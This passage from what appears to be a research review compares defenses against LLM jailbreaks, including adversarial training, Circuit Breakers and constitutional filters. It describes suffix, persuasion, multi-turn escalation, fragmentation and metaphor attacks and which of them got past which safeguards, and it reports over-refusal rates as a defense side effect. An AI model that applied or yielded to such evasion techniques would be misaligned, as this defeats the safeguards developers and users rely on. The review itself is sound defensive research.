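HarmBench appeared in 2024, too late to have prompted the three best-known suffix defenses, which came out in September and October 2023. The GCG paper, which Zou and colleagues published that July, is a more likely influence. It presented one striking attack rather than a list, along with a shared set of harmful requests and code that researchers could run themselves.

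Suffix attacks may appeal to researchers partly because they are easy to automate. A program can search for suffixes without a person inventing a story or holding a conversation, and researchers can paste the results onto many requests. But the search takes a lot of computation. Robey and colleagues report that GCG's default settings use about 256,000 model queries for a single suffix. Xu and colleagues measured token use for 13 other attacks on a small Llama 3 model. PAIR used about 74,000 tokens per attempt and a multi-turn attack called ActorBreaker about 82,000, while a search that optimizes tokens used 444,000. Computing needs alone would therefore favor readable attacks over suffix searches. The convenience of suffixes must have another source, such as the available code or the ease of reusing them, and benchmarks add to both.

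A second explanation is that researchers carried over habits from image research. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* deliberately takes one defense from each of three standard types used for images, and states that inventing new ones was not the goal. SmoothLLM adapts a method that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. Such methods suit suffixes because a suffix, like a small change to an image's pixels, leaves the original input intact. A role-play prompt often has no clean original to restore. Researchers with this background might well have started with suffixes even if nobody had published a benchmark.

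But those habits may come from an earlier shared test. The same paper argues that the standard threat in image research made results comparable but kept academics working on questions that had "outlived their usefulness". Gilmer and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2018. If they are right, an older benchmark may have shaped the tools that researchers brought to language models, so this explanation doesn't rule out steering.

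Researchers may also have concentrated on suffixes because they seemed more dangerous. This was reasonable in 2023, since some suffixes also worked on commercial models, which developers had trained mainly against human-written attacks. Later results did not show suffixes to be clearly more effective than other attacks. On the five open models where Chu and colleagues ran all three attacks, the suffix attack GCG and TAP each succeeded 57% of the time on average, and PAIR 53%. PAIR and TAP also need no access to a model's internals, so more people can use them. Researchers building defenses in September 2023 could not have made this comparison, because PAIR did not appear until October. All four researchers behind SmoothLLM also worked on PAIR, and the 2024 revision of their SmoothLLM paper reports how the defense performed against it.

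Attack research, at least, has shifted as new threats have appeared. In the collection by Iyer and colleagues, the share of distinct attacks aimed at getting past safety training fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while the share that hijack a system or its tools grew from 5% to 16%. The older jailbreak benchmarks evidently did not stop researchers from studying agents, but new benchmarks for agents appeared in the same period, so researchers could have been following either the new threats or the new benchmarks.

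### Evidence that could settle the question

A dated record of which attacks each defense paper tests would help distinguish these explanations. If attack lists steer research, defense papers should start testing against an attack soon after a major benchmark adds it, while attacks of similar age, strength and compute requirements that the benchmark left out should remain rare in those papers. If convenience matters more, an attack's use should rise whenever someone releases good code for it, whether or not a benchmark includes it.

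The record could also show whether researchers with a background in image robustness choose suffix defenses more often than others using the same benchmarks. If perceived danger is the main influence, their choices should follow which attacks work on current models and which companies see in real use.

An experiment that randomly assigned teams to different attack lists would give stronger evidence. Organizers could give every team the same model and deadline, then test each defense on all the listed attack families and one held-out family. If teams given mostly suffix attacks built better suffix defenses and weaker role-play defenses than the others, the lists would be the likely cause. The experiment would mainly test the effects of training data and tuning, and it would be too short to show whether years of published rankings change which defenses researchers choose to work on.

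## Does training against listed attacks protect against unlisted ones?

A narrow list of attacks would matter less if training on it also protected a model against unlisted attacks. Researchers can check this by training a model against some attacks and then testing it on a family of attacks left out of training. Mazeika and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with R2D2, which trains a model against only the GCG attack.

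### R2D2 and its training on GCG

GCG is too slow to run from scratch at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 test cases and improves them gradually. At each step, it draws eight from the pool, runs five rounds of GCG on them against the current model, and updates the model to resist the resulting attacks. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. Training took 500 steps, or 16 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

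Each update reduces the sum of three losses. Two of them concern the attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)\big)\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful request with its current suffix, and $t_i$ is the agreeable opening that GCG optimizes the suffix to produce. $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with $t$. The "away" loss falls as the agreeable opening becomes less likely, from 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.01 at a probability of 0.01. The "toward" loss falls as a fixed refusal, $t_{\text{refusal}}$, becomes more likely. The third, a utility loss, trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

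GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. Protection against other attacks varied much more. The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model with similar code. The table's attack success rates cover all 400 of HarmBench's text behaviors, so its GCG figure differs slightly from the 5.9% above.

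| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt, an older token search | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Every attack became less successful, but TAP's success rate fell by less than six points. Mazeika and colleagues note that robustness improved least against methods unlike GCG, such as PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot, in which a language model writes new prompts based on earlier ones. They suggest that adversarial training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

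Similarity to GCG doesn't explain the whole table, though. Human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN's prompts are readable, unlike GCG's, yet the success rates of both fell by more than 50 points. One possible reason is that Zephyr rarely refused to begin with. On the 200 standard behaviors, it complied with 83% of plain requests, while R2D2 complied with 1%. Some of the protection may therefore have come from learning to refuse at all, which would help against any attack that relied on the model rarely refusing. But TAP still succeeded on 76.5% of the same behaviors. A developer who tested R2D2 on them with only plain requests and GCG, which never succeeded, would have thought it almost perfect.

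### Training on persuasion instead of suffixes

*HarmBench* has no matching model trained on readable attacks, but *MixAT* (2025) does. *MixAT* trained Zephyr 7B on requests that a language model had reworded using persuasion techniques, and also tested R2D2 and a defense that trains on embedding shifts. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a program can alter those numbers directly, which is much faster than searching for real tokens.

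MixAT itself combines persuasion and embedding shifts. The set of attacks it trains on is:

$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

$R(x)$ contains the persuasive rewrites of a request $x$, and $\delta$ is a shift in the embeddings of size at most $\varepsilon$. The table shows attack success rates. In the last column, a request counts as broken if at least one attack in the suite worked.

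| Trained on | Persuasion | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG (R2D2) | 65% | 15% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% |
| Persuasion | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Embedding shifts (better of two versions) | 25% | 27.5% | 55% | 12.5% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Both combined (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% |
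| MixAT and GCG | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Persuasion attacks still succeeded 65% of the time against the model trained on GCG, and GCG succeeded 55% of the time against the one trained on persuasion. An attacker who could try every attack in the suite would have succeeded on 77.5% of requests in either case. Training on persuasion also protected against TAP and PAIR, which produce readable prompts too, but much less against human-written jailbreaks.

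Training with MixAT cut GCG's success rate from 85% to 12.5%, even though the training included no suffixes. The embedding shifts used in the training probably account for this, since training on them alone also brought the rate down to 12.5%. GCG and embedding shifts both use a model's gradients to alter its input, whether or not the result makes sense to a person.

All the success rates in these results are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with a test of only 40 requests. If so, a five-point difference is just two requests. The figures for R2D2 also conflict with HarmBench's. TAP succeeded 60.8% of the time in HarmBench and 15% here, while human-written jailbreaks succeeded 13.6% of the time in HarmBench and 45% here. The teams presumably ran or counted these attacks differently. Both found that R2D2 stops GCG but often fails against other attacks, though they disagree about which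 ones.

Broader protection also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Zephyr answered 98.8% before this training, 74% after MixAT, and 56.4% after MixAT with GCG. R2D2 answered only 33.6%. Some of the apparent transfer to unfamiliar attacks may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse, which also blocks harmless requests.

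### Circuit Breakers and its claim to work against any attack

One response to poor transfer is to add more attacks to the training data. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on GCG and HarmBench, tried to build an "attack-agnostic" defense without training on attacks. They reasoned that prompts can vary endlessly, but a model has to pass through certain internal states to write harmful text, so a defense that disrupts those states should work whichever attack is used.

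The training uses one set of harmful texts and another of ordinary conversations and refusals. The method compares the new model's internal representations with those of the frozen original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{s}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\,\mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)\qquad \mathcal{L}_{r}=\lVert \mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-\mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

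For a harmful text $x_s$, the first loss pushes the new representation away from the old one until the two are at right angles, where the cosine is zero. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the loss stops pushing at that point. The second loss keeps the representation of an ordinary text $x_r$ close to the original. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. If the training works, a model that begins a harmful answer produces nonsense or a refusal instead of completing it.

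Some models already refused harmful requests so reliably that they seldom entered the states the researchers wanted to change. The researchers therefore removed the user's request from some training examples and kept only the harmful answer.

On Mistral 7B, transferred TAP prompts succeeded 17.5% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 68.7% against R2D2. PAIR's rates were 23.3% and 59.9%. R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack it was trained on, which succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2 and 11.2% against Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers barely changed the model's score on a test of conversational ability, while R2D2 scored about a fifth lower than the original model.

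The method still depends on lists in two ways. Zou and colleagues chose its settings using ready-made attacks from HarmBench's development set, although they did not train on those attacks. The method also needs examples of harmful content. When they trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model protected best against its own category, and its protection against other categories depended largely on how similar they were to that one. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, transferred better than training on cybercrime. For a developer using this method, the choice of harms in the training data therefore matters more than the choice of attacks.

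*AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested Circuit Breakers with new suffixes. The researchers trained a language model on millions of successful suffixes from GCG searches, so that it could write new ones in seconds. With 200 suffixes per request, it got an undefended Llama 2 7B Chat to comply with 95 of 100 test requests. With Circuit Breakers added, it succeeded on none of the 100. The researchers then tried all 520 requests in their version of AdvBench and succeeded on ten. They suspect that the suffixes that worked produced internal states unlike any in the defense's training data.

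That is good protection against fresh examples of a familiar attack. But the suffix writer had learned from the undefended model, so its suffixes did not target the defense. Attacks designed against Circuit Breakers did far better. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% on two models for an attack that alters embeddings. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to that kind of attack and reached 100%. The attack requires the model's weights, and Schwinn cautions that the result might not carry over to ordinary prompts. However, the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% on HarmBench using text alone.

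### New combinations of familiar techniques

Many new jailbreaks reuse old techniques, so a model might resist each technique alone but fail when an attacker combines them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The attack combined a comparison of good and bad answers, an expert role, and a request that the model assess its own answer.

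The comparison alone succeeded 14.3% of the time. Adding the expert role raised the rate to 28.6%, and adding the self-assessment instead raised it to 71.4%. All three together also reached 71.4%, so adding the expert role to the strongest pair did not raise the rate.

The researchers conclude that safety training had prepared the model for separate techniques but not for their combinations. The evidence for this is thin. They used ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm, but every success rate they report is a multiple of one-seventh, so a rise from 14.3% to 71.4% means that the attack worked in five categories instead of one. They also tested the comparison on its own but not the self-assessment, which might have worked just as well without the comparison. OpenAI's training data is not public, so it is impossible to know which techniques the model had already been trained on.

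*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that new jailbreaks recombine known skills, and that training a model on a broad enough range of skills can therefore protect it against attacks it has never seen.

The disagreement is over whether a model trained against individual attack techniques can resist new combinations of them. If it can't, broad training soon becomes impractical, since 20 techniques can be combined in more than a million ways. *MixAT* offers a small test with persuasive rewrites and embedding shifts. When a model was trained on only one of the two, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% or 67.5% of requests, depending on which was used. Training one model on both without combining them lowered the figure to 22.5%, and applying the shifts to the persuasive rewrites lowered it to 15%. Most of the benefit came from including both techniques, which favors the view that models can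 handle new combinations, although two kinds of attack on one small model cannot settle the question.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) report even stronger transfer in *AttentionSwitch*. Their defense strengthens or weakens the output of selected attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text, without changing the model's weights. They trained it on equal numbers of plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts, then tested it on nine types of attack, six of them new to the defense. Training on only 60 harmful and 60 harmless examples raised the share of attacks that OpenChat 3.5 rejected from 43% to 97%. With a quarter as many examples, the share still reached 92%.

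The transfer looks much broader than R2D2's, but this defense was trained on more than one kind of attack, and the unseen attacks may have been similar to those used in training. Most of the optimized attacks that Obidov and colleagues describe are token searches related to GCG. Some of the models also had high rejection rates without any defense, including Llama 3.1, which rejected 87% of the attacks.

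A rejection rate can easily mislead, because a model that refuses almost everything will appear to have training that generalizes to any attack. In a comparison of AttentionSwitch with ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on 30 examples rejected 98.7% of attacks but answered only 4.4% of harmless requests. With AttentionSwitch, it rejected 99.6% of attacks and answered 98% of harmless requests.

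Developers can also update the list quickly as new attacks appear, rather than try to predict them. *Rapid Response* (2024) assumes that a defender has seen one successful example of each new jailbreak strategy. A language model writes up to 1,000 variants of each example, and the defender trains a filter on them. More variants generally helped, but the reported averages combine attacks like those in training with less familiar ones, so they don't show how well the filter handled the latter. The first attacker to use a new strategy could also still succeed.

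### Organizing training data by forbidden content

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report that they first fine-tuned models on successful attacks, but the protection did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. They then built filters based on what the attacker wants instead of how the attacker asks for it.

The defense starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to block and which to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules block advice on acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of common household ones. A language model with no training to refuse then writes example requests and answers covering each rule. One filter trained on these examples checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway through.

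Known attack styles still entered the training data. Sharma and colleagues translated and reworded the examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. For the version that outsiders tested, they also had a model write new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. They trained the prompt filter to block any attempt to agree on a code with the model, even when the subject is harmless. Adding more kinds of disguise to the training data generally improved the filters. The constitution determines which subjects the data covers, but a list of attacks still helps determine what the examples look like.

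In the main test, the researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's. However, the prototype they were attacking also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product.

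An improved version of the filters, trained to block chemical-weapons content, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The researchers tested it on 5,681 attacks that used disguises absent from its training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks. It blocked 95% of them, while the same model without filters blocked 14%. This is strong evidence of transfer, but the researchers set the filters' thresholds using their collection of jailbreaks, which may have included some of the held-out attacks. Bounty program participants also never attacked this version.

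*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that worked in further testing. Some attackers scattered a request in harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in metaphors or substitute words, so that the answer looked innocent to a filter that could not see the question. These disguises also made the model less capable. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one of two attacks tested and to 49% with the other.

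The team addressed this by having a single filter read the prompt and answer together. They reused the existing prompt filter without training it specially for this, so the improvement did not depend on adding the two new attacks to a list. Later versions used less compute by sending only suspicious conversations to a larger filter. The table shows how often red-teamers found a serious weakness, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the usual detail.

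| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter reading both | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 |
| Version for production | 1 | 198,000 |

The production version refused 0.05% of traffic, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours. The steady improvement in the table is less certain than it looks. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up fewer than two serious weaknesses, so finding only one could be luck. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

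### Similarity depends on what the defense examines

Sharma and colleagues unexpectedly found that the filter that checks answers did better on attacks with unfamiliar disguises than on attacks with familiar ones. They suggest that the disguises made the prompts look new, but the answers still resembled those in the training data. The unfamiliar attacks also tended to produce poorer answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

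Two attacks can be very different for one defense and similar for another. A role-play prompt and a GCG suffix have little text in common, so a model trained only on suffixes is poorly prepared for role-play. If both attacks produce the same chemical recipe in plain English, a filter that checks the model's output can treat them alike. The filter loses this advantage when the attacker also has the model disguise the recipe.

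Similarity therefore seems to matter a great deal, but it is a weak predictor. Researchers usually decide that two attack families are similar after seeing protection carry over from one to the other, and then offer the similarity as the explanation. R2D2's success in HarmBench against human-written jailbreaks would have been hard to predict from the text of the prompts. *MixAT* includes one attempt at an independent measure, the angle between the attacks' numerical representations. By this measure, persuasive rewrites with embedding shifts were closer overall to GCG prompts than the other training attacks were, which is consistent with MixAT's protection against GCG. A stricter test would measure these distances first, use them to predict which held-out families will succeed, and only then run the attacks.

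## Are multi-turn attacks a separate family that single-turn tests miss?

Every attack in HarmBench's original list ends in a single input, so a good score gives no direct evidence of how a defense handles a conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether defenses that did well against single-turn attacks also withstood people who could send several messages. Most of the defenses failed badly, but the extra turns may not be the only reason, because people also differ from automated attacks in other ways.

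### Human testers against four defenses

Li and colleagues tested four defenses, all built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on 240 of HarmBench's text behaviors. RR is the Circuit Breakers method. LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to switch to a refusal even after starting a harmful answer. CYGNET is a closed commercial model that also uses circuit breaking.

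The researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, on the three open defenses. Experienced human testers attacked all four defenses through a chat interface, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. A human success counted only if GPT-4o also judged the answer harmful, which probably made the human figures somewhat too low. The table shows attack success rates, and its combined figure counts a behavior as broken if any of the six automated attacks worked.

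| Defense | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0%, reported by its developers | Not tested | 70.4% |

On the open defenses, people beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. The automated scores were also a poor guide to which defense was stronger. CYGNET looked better than RR against automated attacks, yet people broke it more often. (Li and colleagues warn against comparing CYGNET's two figures directly, because its developers may have used a different setup.)

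These results bear on whether attack lists lead researchers to build narrow defenses. Li and colleagues left out defenses optimized against a particular attack, including R2D2, which was trained on GCG, so such training cannot explain the failures. An attack list could still have influenced the defenses in subtler ways, such as through the settings of Circuit Breakers. Li and colleagues also note that refusal training often uses short, single-turn conversations, so a developer can avoid training on any listed attack and still prepare a model mainly for single messages.

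### Skill, turns and attempts changed together

Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench behaviors, 91.62% took more than one turn. That doesn't prove the extra turns were necessary, because nobody asked the testers to try with a single message. The testers also had other advantages over the automated attacks. They could read each reply and adapt to the defense, while the automated attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings. They could also send as many messages as they wanted within 30 minutes and choose among three settings for how random the model's answers were. But two of the automated attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, could use the model's internals, which the testers could not see.

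The testers often used tactics familiar from single-turn attacks. Li and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by main tactic into seven groups, including fictional or emotional framing and disguised wording. Only one group, in which harmless-looking messages gradually add up to a harmful request, depends entirely on having several turns. Some testers used the conversation partly to learn which words triggered a defense, then started again without them.

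A program can evidently do much of what the human testers did. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) automated Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually and builds on the model's own replies. They made 20 attempts at each of ten objectives. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B and 64.2% against the original. The Circuit Breakers paper had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for a range of unfamiliar single-turn attacks. The objectives and judges differed, so the size of the gap between the single-turn and multi-turn results is uncertain.

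The attacking program had up to ten turns and could back up and try again ten times, so it still combined turns with attempts. Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, report a striking gain from longer conversations that has the same problem. Their attacker succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. But it sent another message only if the previous one had failed, which made every extra turn a fresh attempt. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once with probability

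$$1-(1-0.35)^5\approx 88\%$$

Retries alone could therefore produce a gain of about this size. But real attempts are not independent, since a request that a model firmly refuses once will probably fail again. So context and feedback may still have helped, though the experiment can't show how much.

### Conversations packed into one message

A more direct test is to keep an attack's content and remove the turns. Li and colleagues had released 537 successful conversations as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset (MHJ). In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined the user's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, using three fixed layouts, a conversion they call M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"). They compared the results with replays of the original conversations on four models.

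| Model | Original conversation | Each layout alone | Best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

The last column overstates how well the single prompts work, because it gives the attacker three attempts instead of one. Individually, the layouts did better than the conversation in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. The single prompts could also produce less harmful answers than the conversations. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the original conversations produced an answer with the maximum harm score, compared with at most 22.9% for any one layout.

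Even so, a single message preserved most of the attacks' success. Bullwinkel and colleagues found something similar when they pasted whole Crescendo conversations, including the model's replies, into one prompt. The model's internal activity was almost identical to that in the real conversation, and the attack generally still worked. The study covered only five conversations, and an attacker would first need to obtain or write the replies. But the result suggests that the accumulated text matters more than its division into turns.

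M2S is limited as a test of conversation because Ha and colleagues replayed messages that testers had originally written in response to other models. The testers could not adapt these messages when a new model refused unexpectedly, so the comparison leaves out the main advantage of a live conversation. Ha and colleagues also found that some tactics, such as getting a model to continue after it had refused, still needed separate turns.

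The single prompts also came from conversations that had already worked. A benchmark could include them as single-turn attacks, but only after someone had discovered them, and the six automated attacks had mostly failed to find anything as effective. Single-turn tests may therefore miss these weaknesses more because the usual automated searches do not cover the right prompts than because one message cannot exploit them.

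### How much depends on the search budget

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined the search itself by dividing five multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts for choosing a strategy, writing messages, revising failed ones, judging answers and deciding when to continue or start again. The five are Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-in-the-Door and the attack from *X-Teaming* (2025), which uses several cooperating agents.

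The researchers ran these attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviors under two budgets. The generous one followed each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited one allowed ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The table shows ASR against GPT-5.

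| Attack | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 50 exchanges, three judges | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19% | 18.3% |

Crescendo ranks last in the first column and second in the last column. Chain of Attack succeeded much less often when it could no longer keep backtracking. The smaller budget barely affected Foot-in-the-Door, but the stricter judging eliminated most of its successes. Reported multi-turn success rates above 80% can therefore depend heavily on how long the attacker may search and what counts as success.

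When Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between attacks, the part that wrote the messages made the most difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under the strict conditions, both write each message after reading the earlier replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the two attacks' success. If so, M2S's recorded scripts understate what a live attacker gains from conversation. An attack combining Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rules for revising and restarting beat both originals on 19 of 21 models.

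The experiment has no matching single-turn attack, so it can't measure how much multiple turns help. It does show that "add multi-turn attacks to the benchmark" is too vague an instruction, because two benchmarks could include the same five attacks and rank them in nearly opposite orders.

### The same requests with one turn and several

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations covering 2,665 harmful requests, and compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same requests. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the conversations grew from two turns to six. In the five categories of harm where single-turn prompts had worked least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

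Using the same requests removes one source of error, but a separate program wrote the single-turn prompts. Those prompts also apparently weren't selected for success, whereas Song and colleagues had accepted new conversations into the benchmark only if they succeeded in at least 75% of trials across several models and judges. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-turn scores also made a large increase more likely.

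In a smaller test, the researchers compared 50 requests from outside the benchmark with newly written conversations. This time they did not first select the conversations that worked.

| Target model | Original request | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains are much smaller here, and on Llama the longer conversations did worse than the shorter ones, possibly because the attacking program had trained mainly on two to six turns and strayed further from the request in longer conversations. The single-turn column also includes plain requests with no added attack, so even these gains may overstate the benefit of using multiple turns.

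Repeating the MHJ conversations unchanged raised their success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 48.8% on one attempt to 77.5% within ten, as measured with the safety classifier Llama Guard. The repeats added no turns or feedback; they worked because the model's answers varied randomly and the attacker needed only one harmful answer.

The choice of judge could matter even more than the number of attempts. On the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard classified 83.3% of MultiBreak's conversations as successful attacks, while GPT-4o mini classified 26.6% as successful. A gain of ten or twenty points from single-turn to multi-turn attacks is hard to interpret when two judges can differ by more than fifty points on the same benchmark.

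*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) avoids this problem by counting money transfers instead of harmful answers. In a public 2026 competition, people tried to persuade a simulated bank's payment agent to send money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, sending either the last message alone or the full sequence.

Full sequences greatly helped one kind of attack and did not help most others. At one security level, they produced 113 forbidden transfers, 111 of which came from a group of 103 attempts that used a forged receipt. Attacks on a payment agent may differ from attempts to extract harmful information, and the messages were again replayed, so they could not be adapted to the model's replies. Still, the result suggests that multi-turn attacks don't form a family with one mechanism, and that only some attacks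 exploit the extra turns.

### What a defender should do about it

If extra turns mainly give attackers more attempts, limiting retries should help. The results on GPT-5 suggest that such limits would weaken Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker but hardly affect Crescendo. They would also inconvenience ordinary users who rephrase their questions, and an attacker might get around them by opening more accounts.

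If the accumulated text is what matters, a defender has to decide how much of it a safety check should read. *Automating Deception* (2025) reports that attacks seeking help with illegal activities succeeded against GPT-4o mini 0.7% of the time in one turn and 33.5% over several turns. It recommends judging each request independently of the earlier conversation, so that a harmless pretext cannot excuse a harmful request. But it also recommends becoming stricter as a conversation progresses, especially after a user has tested the model's limits, which requires keeping track of the earlier conversation.

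Bullwinkel and colleagues' work offers some support for judging an answer with little context. They trained classifiers to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the model's internal activity, with more than 99% accuracy on new single-turn examples. As the researchers restored more of the earlier conversation, the classifiers generally rated the same harmful Crescendo answer as less harmful. This may be partly because the classifiers were trained only on single-turn examples, so the format was unfamiliar. Still, the finding suggests that context, which can help reveal harm, can also make it harder to detect.

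A sensible system would judge the latest answer by itself and then check whether the conversation as a whole adds up to something harmful, because neither check is enough alone. Without the earlier turns, a check cannot interpret a request to expand on the previous answer, and it will miss a harmful plan spread over several innocent-looking replies. But a check that uses the whole conversation may be misled by a false story established at the start.

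M2S also gives a reason to keep improving single-turn judgment, because conversation tracking won't fix a model's failure when all the messages arrive together. For agents, a defender can sometimes check actions with ordinary program code instead of relying on the model's judgment. In tests by Uchibeke, whose company promotes such checks, the models alone made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 trials at three security levels. When code checked each recipient before payment, they made none in 69,297. The number of turns makes no difference to this kind of check.

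### Defenses trained on conversations

Researchers began building defenses for multi-turn conversations soon after these weaknesses became known. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted four existing training methods using 1,680 multi-turn dialogues, added a method of their own, and tested all five against automated multi-turn attacks. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, including the share of harmless prompts from PHTest that the model refused and its score on a set of programming problems.

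| Added training | ActorAttack ASR | Crescendo ASR | Harmless prompts refused | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 34% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
| Examples of refusals | 19.5% | 8% | 57.3% | 54.3% |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 17.5% | 14% | 41% | 58.5% |
| Unlearning harmful answers | 38.5% | 12% | 35.3% | 62.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 10% | 52% | 59.8% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10% | 28.7% | 59.8% |

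The circuit-breaker row is especially relevant to attack lists because the same method did badly against people and automated Crescendo when trained on single-turn examples, but much better when trained on multi-turn data. This suggests that the earlier weakness came at least partly from the examples rather than the method. The comparison is not controlled, since the attacks and judges differed between studies. The multi-turn dialogues came from the team that developed ActorAttack, so the fall in Crescendo's success rate is better evidence than the ActorAttack results that the protection carries over to other attacks.

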